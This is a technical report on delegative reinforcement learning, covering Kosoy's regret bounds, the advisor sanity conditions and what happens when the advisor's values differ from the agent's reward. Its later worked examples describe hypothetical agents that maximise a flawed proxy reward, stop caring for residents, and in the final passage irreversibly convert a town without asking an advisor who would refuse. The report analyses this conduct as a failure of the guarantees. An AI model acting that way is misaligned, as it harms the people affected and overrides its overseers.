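# When the advisor's values differ from the agent's reward in delegative reinforcement learning

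## How delegation keeps a learning agent out of traps

Delegative reinforcement learning is a mathematical model of an agent that learns by acting in an unfamiliar environment and may, on any round, let an advisor, usually a human, choose the action. By watching the advisor's choices, the agent learns which actions are irreversible mistakes without having to make them. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the idea in a series of online posts. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) then proved that over a long enough horizon such an agent does almost as well as one that knew the environment from the start, provided that the advisor meets a condition Kosoy calls sanity. MIRI announced the result in *New paper* (2019), describing the aim as a deep understanding of learning systems that keep a human in the loop and have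 formal guarantees, including guarantees of safety. It also conceded that the models "still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions". This report examines the assumption about the advisor.

### Reward, discounting and regret

The environment is a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state, and, for each state s and action a, a probability distribution over the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward function R assigns every state a number between 0 and 1. R is called the specified reward because it is the function the designers gave the agent to maximise, whether or not it captures what anybody wants.

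Rewards further off count for less. A reward n rounds ahead carries the weight γⁿ, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and the utility of a whole history of states x₀, x₁, x₂, … is

U = (1−γ) · [R(x₀) + γR(x₁) + γ²R(x₂) + …].

The factor (1−γ) keeps U between 0 and 1. The effective horizon is about 1/(1−γ) rounds, so an agent with γ = 0.99 plans about a hundred rounds ahead, and one with γ = 0.999 plans about a thousand.

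Regret is the expected utility of the best policy for the true environment minus the expected utility of the agent's own policy. An agent that starts out ignorant will normally have some regret. The goal is for this regret to shrink to 0 as γ approaches 1, so that the share of utility lost to early mistakes becomes negligible over a long horizon.

### Why trial and error fails

Kosoy's example of how this hope can fail has two states and two actions. The agent gets a reward of 1 per round in state s₁ and 0 in state s₂. In the first world, action a keeps the agent in s₁, while action b sends it to s₂, which it can never leave. The second world is the same except that a and b are swapped.

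Before its first move, the agent has no evidence about which world it is in. Suppose it takes action a first with probability p. It then falls into s₂ with probability 1−p in the first world and p in the second. A fall adds γ to its regret, because the agent loses all reward after the first round. The two regrets add up to at least γ for every p, so the regret is at least γ/2 in one of the worlds. With γ = 0.999 this bound is 0.4995, and a longer horizon brings it closer to one half. A cleverer agent faces the same bound, because the fall can happen before its first observation.

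The attainable value of a state is the most long-run value still reachable from it, whether or not the agent ever collects any. A state is a trap by R if entering it permanently lowers the attainable value measured by R. In the example, s₂ is a trap by R because entering it lowers that value from 1 to 0.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and classify the known ways around it. The most common is to assume that every error is recoverable, either because somebody periodically resets the agent or because every state remains reachable from every other. A less obvious version of the same assumption is to compare the agent only with what was still possible after its earlier mistakes. By that standard, an agent in Hell scores perfectly, because all actions there are equally bad. Kosoy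 points out that algorithms that meet such standards for sufficiently general environments do so by exploring randomly, and therefore eventually enter every trap they come across. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, likewise write that trial and error works only where one has assumed catastrophe to be impossible. Trial and error may be fine for a game-playing program, but it is no use for a surgical robot, or for Kosoy's spacecraft, if no simulation is faithful enough to train in.

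The remaining options use outside knowledge. Designers can list forbidden actions in advance or supply a policy they know to be safe, or the agent can ask an advisor. Kosoy prefers asking because much of what people know about avoiding disaster is complex, hard to formalise and partly intuitive, and a person can act on it without spelling it out.

### What the advisor has to do

The model represents delegation as one extra action, written ⊥. When the agent plays ⊥, the advisor picks an ordinary action, which affects the environment exactly as if the agent had taken it. A ruinous action therefore does the same damage when the advisor picks it. The agent sees both the advisor's action and the state that follows.

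The condition on the advisor uses two sets of actions. To define the wider set, A₀(s), let Q(s, a, γ) be the largest expected utility the agent can still reach after taking action a in state s, and let Q₀(s, a) be its limit as γ approaches 1. In this limit, losing reward for a finite time does not affect the value, and only permanent losses matter. A₀(s) contains the actions with the highest Q₀ in state s, which are the actions that lose no long-run value as measured by R.

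An action that loses fifty rounds of reward and then lets the agent carry on as before belongs to A₀, because the loss is at most 50·(1−γ), which vanishes as γ approaches 1. An action that permanently lowers the best reachable reward does not belong, even if the drop is only from 1 to 0.99. If the best available operation kills the patient with probability 3%, and an alternative does so with probability 3.1% but is otherwise equivalent in the long run, only the first is in A₀. Membership is relative to the actions available in that state, so an action can be "safe" in this sense and still be dangerous in the ordinary sense. A₀ also concerns only which rewards stay reachable, so an agent can take actions in A₀ forever and earn nothing, for example by idling in a state from which it could reach a reward of 1.

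The narrower set, A⋆(s), contains the actions that are best once the horizon is long enough, meaning that they maximise Q(s, a, γ) for every γ above some threshold below 1. These are the Blackwell optimal actions, and all of them are also in A₀. The idling agent's actions are in A₀ but not in A⋆.

Now take an advisor who in state s picks action a with probability υ(a | s). The support of the advisor in s is the set of actions with probability above zero. For a fixed number ε between 0 and 1, the advisor is ε-sane when two clauses hold in every state s:

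1. The advisor's support lies inside A₀(s).
2. Some action in A⋆(s) has probability greater than ε.

Put plainly, a sane advisor never gives up long-run value by R and takes a best action now and then.

The second clause is very weak. Kosoy illustrates this with a multi-armed bandit, the standard problem of choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. No choice in a bandit is irreversible, so an advisor who picks machines at random is ε-sane for any ε below one over the number of machines. If one of ten machines always pays 1 and the others pay nothing, the random advisor earns an average of 0.1 a round. An agent that always delegated would have an average regret of 0.9 a round, so even with a sane advisor, the agent has to learn to choose better than the advisor does to earn a high reward.

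The first clause is much stricter. It allows no exceptions and applies in every state, including states that the advisor would never have reached without the agent's help. An advisor may satisfy it in familiar states but not in unfamiliar ones, just as a careful driver may be unable to fly a plane.

The definition of a sane advisor does not refer to motives. Both clauses compare the advisor's action probabilities with values computed from R. An advisor can satisfy them out of devotion to R, out of habit, in pursuit of a different goal that happens to require the same caution, or even by choosing actions with a coin flip. Because the theorem constrains the advisor's behaviour and not its goals, it can hold under some differences between the advisor's values and R, but not all. The probabilities υ(a | s) depend only on the current state, so events between round 1 and round 10,000 can change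 the advisor's behaviour only if the state records them.

### The algorithm

The agent begins with N hypotheses, each describing both how the world responds to actions and how the advisor behaves. In every hypothesis, the advisor is ε-sane for the world that hypothesis describes. R is the same in all of them, so the agent does not need to learn what to maximise. It starts with equal belief in every hypothesis and divides time into blocks of T rounds. A hypothesis is live until the agent discards it.

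1. At the start of a block, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current beliefs.
2. On each round it proposes an action that is Blackwell optimal according to the drawn hypothesis and that the hypothetical advisor would take with probability above ε. Clause 2 of sanity guarantees that there is one.
3. It checks the proposal against every live hypothesis. If the advisor takes the action with positive probability according to all of them, the agent takes it. If even one live hypothesis puts that probability at zero, the agent delegates.
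4. It observes the new state, and the advisor's action if it delegated, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.
5. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the drawn hypothesis in the middle of a block, then for the rest of the block it takes any action that passes the check in step 3, and delegates when no action passes.

Drawing a hypothesis and acting on it for a while is an established method called posterior sampling. Kosoy adds a check on the actions the agent takes on its own. If the true hypothesis is still live, any such action has positive probability under the true advisor's policy, and by clause 1 an action in the support of that policy loses no long-run value. The same clause covers the advisor's choice when the agent delegates, so the agent stays out of traps, as defined by R, in both cases. The agent never checks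 its own model of the world to see whether an action leads to a trap. It relies only on the fact that the advisor might take the same action. Any positive probability is enough, even one in a billion, which is harmless as long as a sane advisor's probability of taking a ruinous action is exactly zero.

Without the discarding in step 5, a far-fetched hypothesis that the data never quite refute could block a useful action indefinitely. The step may also make the agent discard the true hypothesis, but Kosoy bounds the probability of that by η(N−1).

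In the first of the two worlds, A₀(s₁) contains only a, so by clause 1 a sane advisor always chooses a there. In the second, a sane advisor always chooses b. The agent therefore starts with two hypotheses, each with probability one half. Suppose the first world is the real one, but the agent draws the second hypothesis and proposes b. Under the first hypothesis, the advisor has zero probability of choosing b, so the agent delegates. The advisor plays a, which is impossible under the second hypothesis, so that hypothesis drops to probability zero. The agent then plays a, the only action that passes the check, for the rest of the block and in every later block. A single delegation is enough to identify the world, and the regret is zero, compared with almost one half for the best unaided learner in its worse world.

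This case is a little too easy, because the advisor already behaves perfectly. A harder version adds a third action, c, which in both worlds leads to a side state with reward 0, from which every action returns to s₁. The detour wastes a round but does no lasting harm, so c belongs to A₀(s₁). The advisor now chooses c nine times out of ten and the correct one of a and b otherwise. This advisor is sane for any ε below 0.1, but would average a reward of only about 0.53 a round acting alone. The agent begins by delegating. When the advisor plays c, the agent learns nothing, because both hypotheses give c the same probability, and it must delegate again when it returns to s₁. It takes ten delegations on average for the advisor to play a or b. From then on the agent earns 1 every round, nearly twice what its advisor earns. The loss from the nine wasted rounds is at most 9·(1−γ), or 0.009 when γ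 = 0.999.

In both versions, the agent never sees where b leads. It infers from the advisor's choice of a that b is ruinous, and this inference is only as reliable as the assumption that links the advisor's choices to the long-run value of R.

### What Kosoy proved

Theorem 1 of the paper covers any finite list of hypotheses of this kind. Write |A| for the number of actions, and τ for a quantity, averaged over the hypotheses, that measures how much a non-fatal error can cost. For every discount γ close enough to 1 that the Blackwell-optimal actions of every hypothesis are the best ones, the regret of the agent, averaged over which hypothesis is true, is at most

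C · [ ηN + τ/T + √((1−γ)·T·ln N / η) + ((1−γ)·T·ln N / η²)·(1/ε + |A|) ],

where C is a constant that Kosoy leaves unspecified. Each term has a source in the algorithm. The first, ηN, pays for the chance of discarding the truth. The second pays for the disruption each time the agent starts a new block, and longer blocks reduce it. The square root is the price of acting on drawn hypotheses that are wrong. The last term is the price of delegating, and it contains the factor 1/ε + |A|: the more rarely the advisor shows a best action, the longer the agent has to watch.

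The number of delegations has a bound of its own. The probability that the agent delegates more than K times, again averaged over the hypotheses, is at most

C · [ ηN + (ln N / (Kη))·(1/ε + |A|) ].

When the agent delegates over a proposed action, it assigns probability at least η to hypotheses in which the advisor takes that action with probability above ε, and at least η to hypotheses in which the advisor never takes it. Kosoy shows that the agent's expected information gain from watching the advisor is therefore at least of the order of ηε per delegation. The total gain cannot exceed the agent's initial uncertainty, ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of the order of ln N/(ηε), as long as the agent does not discard the true hypothesis. The ten delegations in the example with the lazy advisor are a small instance of this.

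Designers choose η and T. Corollary 1 sets η proportional to (1−γ)^(1/4) and T proportional to (1−γ)^(−1/4), at which point all four terms of the regret bound shrink at the same rate. The result holds for each hypothesis separately instead of on average:

regret < C · Ξ · (1−γ)^(1/4), with Ξ = [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (τ+1)]^(1/4).

The number of delegations grows no faster than about (1−γ)^(−1/4), except with probability of the same order as the regret bound. If the horizon becomes ten thousand times longer, the bound on regret falls to a tenth and the bound on delegations rises tenfold. The fraction of rounds delegated to the advisor therefore approaches zero as the horizon grows.

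These results hold in the limit, and their constants are large. With a thousand hypotheses, ten actions and ε = 0.1, and even with the favorable choices C = 1 and τ = 0, Ξ is about 108,000, and the bound on regret drops below 0.1 only when the horizon exceeds 10²⁴ rounds. The agent may do far better than its bound, as it does in the two-world example, where the regret is zero. Corollary 1 proves that asking an advisor can make learning possible in environments where no unaided learner can succeed, and it specifies exactly what the advisor has to do for that, but it does not predict how well a system of realistic size would perform.

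Kosoy also explained the quantity τ, in the paper and in the post *More precise regret bound for DRL*. It is small when the environment settles quickly into its long-run pattern under the best policy, and larger when settling takes longer. In an environment where the effects of past actions fade slowly, even a recoverable mistake loses a lot of reward.

### What the proof leaves out

The states, actions and hypotheses are all finite, and γ must be known in advance, since η and T depend on it. The list of hypotheses must also include the true one, which is a more awkward requirement. An agent whose list left out the first of the two worlds and held only variants of the second would press b on its first round without asking, because the advisor might press b under every hypothesis on the list. Bayesian methods that ask for help generally have this weakness. Plaut, Zhu and Russell name two conditions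 for them, a prior that contains the true model or an approximation of it and beliefs that are feasible to compute, and note that a finite list satisfies both but is unrealistic in many settings. In Kosoy's case, the list must also contain a model of the advisor that is accurate down to which actions that person would never take.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues removes some of these limits. Their agent needs no list of hypotheses and copes with infinitely many states, by measuring how similar a new situation is to earlier ones and asking for help when nothing similar has come up. Both its average regret per round and its rate of asking go to zero. They pay for this in two ways. The bound deteriorates exponentially with the dimension of the state space, and the yardstick is the mentor's own performance, so the theorem does not show that the agent overtakes a mediocre mentor the way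 Kosoy's agent overtakes the lazy advisor. (They also write that Kosoy's regret bound grows linearly with the number of states. As published, the bound contains the number of hypotheses and no count of states, so a short list over an enormous state space is no handicap in itself.)

### Ways the advisor assumption can fail

Delegative reinforcement learning needs only a sane advisor, meaning one who sometimes takes a best action and never enters a trap. This is a weaker assumption than in an older variant, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where only the advisor knows the reward and the advisor's most likely action must be the best one. The change fits a method Kosoy describes in the discussion under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, of first solving a problem with as many simplifying assumptions as necessary and then loosening them.

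Real advisors have objectives of their own, though. Write W for whatever the advisor cares about. When W differs from R, what happens to the guarantee depends on where they differ:

- W and R may disagree about what is best and agree about what is ruinous. The advisor then keeps to clause 1, and only clause 2 is in doubt.
- R may be the faulty one. An advisor with good values will then decline some of the actions that R ranks highest, and a guarantee stated in terms of R measures the wrong thing.
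- The advisor may be content with an outcome that R counts as a permanent loss, and may bring it about on purpose. That breaks clause 1 outright.
- The advisor may share the agent's view of catastrophe and still blunder into one with a small probability on each round. Such a leak also breaks clause 1, by an amount that looks negligible on any single round and accumulates over a long horizon.

The agent can also cause failures, because in the theorem the advisor's policy is a fixed function of the state. Some of the agent's actions might lead to corrupt states, in which the advisor's behaviour or the reward signal can no longer be trusted. The agent might also persuade an unimpaired advisor to consider an action they would otherwise never take, so that the action enters the advisor's support. Designers can also judge the agent by the advisor's own conduct or beliefs instead of R. A difference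 between W and R then no longer threatens the guarantee in the same way, but the advisor's mistakes do.

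## An advisor with other preferences who avoids the same catastrophes

Suppose an agent and its advisor share a workshop with one machine. On each round, one of them works, rests or smashes the machine. The agent's reward function R gives 1 for working, 0.4 for resting, and 0 on every round after the machine is smashed. The advisor's objective W gives 1 for resting, 0.5 for working, and 0 once the machine is smashed. The advisor rests on 80% of rounds, works on the other 20%, and never smashes the machine. R and W rank working and resting differently, but smashing the machine is a permanent loss under both.

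This advisor is sane for ε = 0.1, because it never smashes and it takes the best action by R, working, with probability 0.2. The older delegative inverse reinforcement learning would rule out an advisor who usually rests. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) lifted that restriction. The post's proof treats the decision to delegate as a separate component, which makes it easy to see how much of the guarantee depends on what the advisor wants.

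### The delegation routine

One part of the 2017 agent draws a hypothesis and recommends the actions that are best according to it. Another part, the delegation routine, decides whether to follow the recommendation or let the advisor act that round. Proposition A.2 of the post concerns only this routine. On each round, the routine receives a set of recommended actions. It also has a list of N candidate descriptions of the advisor, each of which assigns probabilities to the advisor's actions after any history, and two fixed numbers, ε and a discarding threshold δ below 1/N. Its check resembles the one in the 2019 algorithm, but it also specifies when the agent may take an action outside the recommended set. Such an action passes under a description that has not been discarded only if the described advisor takes it with positive probability and takes every recommended action with probability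 at most ε. The routine updates its beliefs about the advisor only after delegating.

R appears nowhere in this procedure, and the descriptions need not be of sane advisors. As long as one description is true and the routine has not discarded it, every action the agent takes on its own lies in the advisor's support. This holds in any environment and for any way of choosing the recommendations. The probability of discarding the true description, averaged over which one is true, is at most (N−1)δ. The expected number of delegations, again while the true description survives, is at most

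ln N / [δ · ln(1 + ε(1−ε)^((1−ε)/ε))],

which is of the order of ln N/(δε). With two descriptions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the agent delegates at most about 1,824 times on average and has at most a 1% chance of losing the truth. Raising δ to 0.1 cuts the first number to 182 and raises the second to 10%.

The proposition therefore implies that the agent is about as safe as its advisor, whatever the advisor is like. If the advisor liked to destroy machines, the bounds would still hold even though the agent might destroy one.

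Adding clause 1 of sanity, which bars the advisor from actions that lose long-run value by R, protects the agent from outcomes that are traps by R. The advisor in the workshop satisfies this clause because the outcome that is catastrophic by R happens to be catastrophic by W too, and the rest of W doesn't affect this half of the guarantee.

Clause 2 enters the proof only in the bound on regret. Consider a block in which the agent has drawn the true hypothesis. By clause 2 the advisor takes at least one of the recommended actions with probability above ε, so no substitute can pass. The agent must then take a best action or delegate, and Kosoy has already bounded the delegations. Without clause 2 the agent could go on taking substitutes forever. They would be safe, and they could be arbitrarily poor. (A "best" action in the post is one that gives up neither long-run value nor, to leading order,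 even a finite stretch of reward. This is slightly looser than the Blackwell optimality of the 2019 paper, but in the workshop both single out working.)

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a more recent design that also divides its guarantee in two. The agent returns control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes optimising risky. One theorem bounds the agent's regret relative to the best mentor. Another guarantees that its optimising policy does not trigger any given event with a simple description before a mentor has triggered it. This condition, too, depends on what mentors have done, whatever their reasons.

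### An agent that outworks its advisor

Suppose the agent knows how to rest but faces two levers, one that starts the work and one that smashes the machine, and does not know which is which. It has one hypothesis for each arrangement, and both describe the advisor correctly. In fact the left lever starts the work.

Whichever hypothesis the agent draws, the agent proposes a lever that the advisor never pulls under the other hypothesis, so the agent delegates. When the advisor rests, the agent learns nothing, because both hypotheses give resting a probability of 0.8. The first time the advisor pulls the left lever, the probability of the other hypothesis drops to zero. This takes five delegations on average, far fewer than the general bound allows. The agent may rest for the rest of that block, since resting also passes the check, but it works every round from the next block on. With γ = 0.999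 and blocks of six rounds, the expected loss is below 0.006.

An agent that always delegated would earn 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52. Plaut and colleagues measure their agent against its mentor, so they would guarantee no more than 0.52 here.

### When the advisor never works

If the advisor instead rests on every round, clause 1 still holds, but clause 2 fails for every ε. If the agent's hypotheses describe this advisor correctly, resting immediately qualifies as a substitute, so the agent rests forever and never delegates. It earns 0.4 and never endangers the machine, but its regret stays at about 0.6 however long the horizon.

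An agent would more plausibly be unsure what kind of advisor it has. Suppose δ = 0.05 and the agent has four hypotheses, which combine the two arrangements of the levers with an advisor who works 20% of the time or one who never works. The agent starts by delegating, and every round of rest shifts its belief toward the advisor who never works. After ten in a row, the two hypotheses with a working advisor each fall below 5%, so the agent discards them and rests from then on. If the advisor does work 20% of the time, the first ten delegations still all produce rest with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The agent then stops delegating too early and earns 0.4 forever, although the machine survives.

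If the agent's list contains only advisors who work 20% of the time but the real advisor never works, the agent delegates on every round. Each round of rest is equally likely under both remaining hypotheses, so neither becomes less probable. The bound on delegations does not cover this case, because no advisor on the list matches the real one. The agent is still safe, since the advisor makes every choice.

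Clause 2 can also fail in some states and hold in others. For example, an advisor might always rest after a round of work and work 20% of the time after a round of rest. An agent with the right hypotheses learns to alternate between working and resting, which earns an average of 0.7, while the advisor alone averages 0.5. The agent falls short of 1 only because it never sees the advisor work two rounds in a row.

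### The price of rare good advice

With three actions, the factor 1/ε + |A| in Theorem 1 of the 2019 paper is 13 when ε = 0.1 and 1,003 when ε = 0.001, which is about 77 times as large.

In Kosoy's Corollary 1, the regret bound contains only the fourth root of this factor, so the bound rises about threefold. The delegation bound rises about 26-fold. Restoring the old regret bound would take a horizon 77 times as long.

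Suppose the advisor in the workshop works on one round in 500, which is often enough for ε = 0.001. The agent now delegates 500 times on average before it sees the advisor work. While waiting, it loses about 0.2 of the attainable reward of 1 if γ = 0.999, but only about 0.003 if γ = 0.99999. A long horizon can make up for an advisor who almost never shows the agent anything useful, but not for one who never does.

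### Why a perfectly consistent advisor can be worse

An advisor who pursued only W would always take an action that W ranks highest. If each state has just one such action, the advisor takes it with probability 1 and every other action with probability 0. Clause 2 then holds only in states where that action is also optimal by R. In the workshop, W ranks resting highest, so this advisor never works and the agent never learns to work. The advisor who follows W less strictly and works one round in five is much more useful to the agent.

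Several advisors can also provide variety. Suppose five people take turns at random, and four always rest while the fifth always works. None of the four satisfies clause 2 alone, but the five together produce the same 80/20 mixture as before. All five must still avoid smashing, because the pool's support includes every action that any member might take.

Random error is a more dangerous source of variety. The Boltzmann model, a common model of imperfect choice, gives every option a positive probability and makes better options exponentially more likely. An advisor who chose among all three actions this way would eventually smash the machine. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a version restricted to policies that satisfy the safety constraints. Its demonstrators may choose poorly by their own rewards but never unsafely,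 which is the same combination that sanity requires.

### Dislike and danger look the same

If the advisor always rests, the agent sees the same behaviour whether the left lever starts the work or smashes the machine. The advisor avoids one lever because work is tiresome and the other because it would smash the machine, and the agent can't learn which is which however often it delegates. The agent can't learn this from the reward beforehand either, because it sees the result of a lever only after somebody pulls it.

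The agent pulls neither lever, which does not minimise regret. If it considers both arrangements equally likely, pulling a lever at random has an expected long-run reward of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for resting. In either arrangement, regret is about 0.5 for the random pull and 0.6 for resting. By staying inside the support, the agent gives up this gamble and never risks the machine. That would be a bad choice by R if the machine were cheap, but most people would want the agent to make it if losing the machine would kill somebody.

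Research on inferring safety constraints from demonstrations faces the same ambiguity. One way to resolve it is to assume the expert wants the known reward. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) looks for higher-reward behaviour that the expert did not choose, and infers that a constraint probably forbids it. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) applies a similar idea to robotic control. The method trains a model of the environment on safe demonstrations and uses it to generate nearby trajectories with higher reward. The learner treats these as examples of forbidden behaviour, so nobody has to carry out an unsafe trajectory.

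The inference makes sense if the expert is trying to maximise R, since a hidden constraint would explain why the expert passes up reward. In the workshop, the resting advisor passes up 0.6 a round by not working, so a learner reasoning this way would wrongly conclude that work is forbidden. The learner would also get no evidence against smashing the machine from the advisor's refusal to do it, because smashing earns nothing.

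Kim and colleagues warn that even when experts do want the reward, demonstrations of a single task tend to produce constraints that forbid everything the expert did not do. They suggest using several tasks with different rewards and the same safety rules. A kitchen helper may make toast or clean dishes, for example, but should never break the plates. With more varied tasks, the experts demonstrate more of the harmless behaviour. Their condition for recovering the constraint exactly is still demanding, since it requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which is nine in a workshop with three states and three actions.

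In Lindner and colleagues' setting, the demonstrators have different rewards, unknown to the learner, but share a set of constraints, each of which caps some accumulated cost. Any mixture of policies that respect these caps also respects them, so the learner restricts itself to mixtures of the demonstrated behaviour. This is safe whenever the demonstrations are safe, even if they are far from optimal. The demonstrations need to be good only for the further result that the learner's performance approaches the best safe performance. Kosoy separates the requirements for safety and performance in the same way, but uses a quite different method.

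They also prove that no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe. For any policy outside the mixtures, there are rewards and constraints under which every demonstrator behaved optimally but that policy is unsafe. The agent in the workshop therefore could not work out which lever is merely tiresome, however cleverly it reasoned. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the resulting constraint "worst-case (pessimistic)". Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to mixtures of old behaviour may do extremely badly on a new task.

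The two approaches differ in how much a learner can infer from a single good example. With only the 80/20 advisor to learn from, Lindner's method would hold the learner to the same mixture and an average reward of 0.52, because working on 20% of rounds might be safe when working on all of them would exceed a cap, for instance on wear. Kosoy's agent sees the advisor work once and then works every round. This is sound in Kosoy's model because the state contains everything that affects what happens next. If the machine wears out, the level of wear has to be part of the state, and seeing the advisor work a fresh machine doesn't show whether they would work a worn one. If the designer left wear out of the state, the agent would wrongly infer from a sane-looking advisor that it is safe to work every round.

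### What the observed reward can correct

Once the advisor has taken the better action in a state, it no longer matters that they usually prefer the other one. The agent knows R and can see which states follow, so it works every round even though its advisor chose rest four times out of five. A disagreement about work and rest results in a few delegations and some lost early reward.

Designers can also satisfy clause 2 without changing the advisor's preferences by asking the advisor to pick at random among all the actions they consider harmless. If the advisor correctly judges harm according to R and the best action is among those they accept, this policy is sane for any ε below one over the number of actions. The advisor doesn't need to judge which harmless action is best. The resting advisor, for example, would work half the time.

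The agent can't correct a disagreement about smashing the machine in the same way, because it would learn from the reward that smashing was a mistake only after the machine was gone.

The correction is always toward R. Acting alone, the original advisor averages 0.9 as measured by W, and this average falls to 0.5 once the agent has learned to work every round. Whether the change is an improvement depends on whether R was the right thing to maximise.

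## A flawed reward and an advisor with the right values

Suppose now that R is the wrong thing to maximise. W is what people want and what the advisor cares about, while R is a stand-in that someone chose because it was easy to measure. The agent observes only R.

Take an agent that helps to run a small town. On each round, the agent or its advisor does one of three things:

- Clip: make paperclips. R gives 1 and W gives 0.
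- Care: look after the residents. R gives 0 and W gives 1.
- Convert: turn the whole town into a paperclip plant, which nobody can undo. From then on R gives some fixed amount r on every round, and W gives 0.

The advisor clips on 20% of rounds, cares on the other 80% and never converts. (Kosoy's model attaches rewards to states instead of actions, but a state can record the last action, so the difference is harmless.)

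### Why W stays attainable

An action is safe for W if it does not lower the attainable W. The actions that are safe for W in a state form the set A₀, now computed from W instead of R.

Write V(s) for the attainable W in state s, in the limit as γ approaches 1. The current round carries the weight 1−γ, so it drops out in this limit. The attainable W after taking action a is therefore the average of V over the states that might come next:

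Q(s, a) = Σ P(t | s, a) · V(t), summed over the next states t.

V(s) is the largest of these numbers over all actions, and the actions that reach this maximum are the ones safe for W. After any such action, the expected value of V in the next state equals V(s).

Suppose the advisor takes only actions that are safe for W. If the agent stays inside the advisor's support, every action is safe for W, whoever takes it. The equality then holds on each round, and chaining the rounds together gives

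E[V(xₙ)] = V(x₀) for every n.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Kosoy uses the same step for R in the proof of the regret bound. The step does not require the function to be the one the agent maximises, so it also works for W, however capable the agent is and however exclusively it pursues R.

The equality holds in expectation, so an unlucky outcome can still be disastrous. If the best available operation kills the patient 3% of the time, V might be 0.97 beforehand and either 1 or 0 afterwards, with an average of 0.97. A finite horizon also requires a small correction, because the attainable value at discount γ can differ from its limit by an amount proportional to 1−γ.

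The agent may also discard the true hypothesis. Because V never exceeds 1, this lowers the expected attainable W, averaged over the hypotheses, by at most η(N−1), the probability of that error over the whole run. With ten hypotheses and η = 0.001, that is 0.009. Limiting the loss over the whole run matters because, as Plaut and colleagues point out, some other regret bounds would only bring the average chance of catastrophe per round to zero, whereas theirs brings the total chance to zero. If the chance of catastrophe on round n were 1/(n+1), the average would go to zero, but the chance of surviving n rounds would be only 1/(n+1).

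### An agent that never delivers any W

Let r = 1. Attainable W is 1 at the start and stays at 1 after a round of clipping, because the town can always go back to care. Conversion would drop it to 0. The advisor chooses only clipping or care, so its support is safe for W.

Under R, the attainable value is 1 both before and after conversion, so conversion is not a trap, and clipping and converting tie for the best action. The advisor clips with probability 0.2, which makes them sane for ε = 0.1, and Kosoy's regret bound applies. The agent may only propose a best action that the advisor takes with probability above ε. Clipping is the only such action, so the agent never converts the town, even though converting is just as good under R.

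The agent also stops caring for anyone, because it learns to clip on every round. It delivers 0 under W, whereas the advisor alone would have averaged 0.8. As long as nobody converts the town, each round yields 1 under exactly one of R and W, so the agent's regret under R equals the value it delivers under W. If a theorem shows that this regret goes to zero, it also implies that the agent stops caring for the residents.

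Suppose the agent has two levers and doesn't know which one clips and which one converts. It delegates until the advisor first pulls the clipping lever. The residents get four rounds of care on average while it waits, perhaps a few more before the current block ends, and none after that.

Keeping W attainable still has value if someone outside the model can intervene. If the designers notice after 1,000 rounds and replace R with W, care from then on is worth about 0.37 when γ = 0.999. After a conversion, the same replacement would gain nothing. But nobody in the model can make this replacement, and the theorem does not guarantee that anyone outside it will.

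The agent can't correct itself by watching the advisor either. R is the same in every hypothesis, so an advisor who cares four times out of five teaches the agent nothing about what people want. An agent using the older delegative inverse reinforcement learning would do better here, because it infers the reward from the advisor. The advisor's most likely action, caring, is also the best one by W, so that agent would learn to care if the theory's other conditions also held.

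### When conversion pays better

Now let r = 2. (Kosoy's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so strictly every R-value should be halved, but the original numbers are easier to follow.)

The advisor is no longer sane by R, because it violates clause 2. Every round of delay loses reward, so converting is the only Blackwell optimal action, and the advisor never takes it. The advisor still satisfies clause 1, because a round of clipping or care leaves conversion available on the next round, and attainable R stays at 2.

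The regret bound no longer holds. A reward of 2 a round remains reachable forever, but an agent that stays inside the advisor's support earns at most 1, so it loses at least half of the attainable R however long the horizon. The argument about W did not depend on R or clause 2, so attainable W is still 1.

Kosoy's 2017 delegation routine lets the agent take any substitute from the advisor's support once it has ruled out the recommended action. The agent therefore clips if its designers tell it to prefer the substitute with the higher R, but cares for the residents if they tell it to copy the advisor's usual choice.

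More generally, preserving W requires every action in the advisor's support to be safe for W, and the regret bound requires the support to include an R-optimal action. Both sets of assumptions can therefore hold only if **every state has an R-optimal action that is safe for W**. This condition is also sufficient, because an advisor who always takes such an action satisfies both.

In the town, this condition holds for every r up to 1 and fails for every r above 1. At r = 1.01, an agent that always clips would lose only 0.01 a round. A one-off bonus can also make the condition fail. If conversion gave a reward of 2 on the first round and 1 on every later round, converting would be the only Blackwell optimal action, but an agent that clipped forever would lose only one unit of reward in total, which is negligible over a long horizon. So when the condition fails, Kosoy's proof no longer applies,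 but the loss may be small.

Kosoy has suggested getting a bound back by comparing the agent with the best policy made up of "good enough" actions that the advisor sometimes takes. With r = 2, that policy clips on every round. The agent would then have almost no regret by the new standard, but it would again deliver no care.

### The agent has to consider an advisor who refuses

So far, the agent's list has included a correct description of the advisor. Under the 2019 algorithm, the list cannot include one when r = 2, because every hypothesis on it must describe an advisor who is sane by R.

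Suppose the agent knows what conversion does. An advisor who is sane by R would convert the town with probability above ε, since nothing else is optimal. Under every hypothesis, then, the advisor might convert the town, so the agent's proposal to do so passes the check. The agent converts the town on the first round without asking the real advisor, who would have refused.

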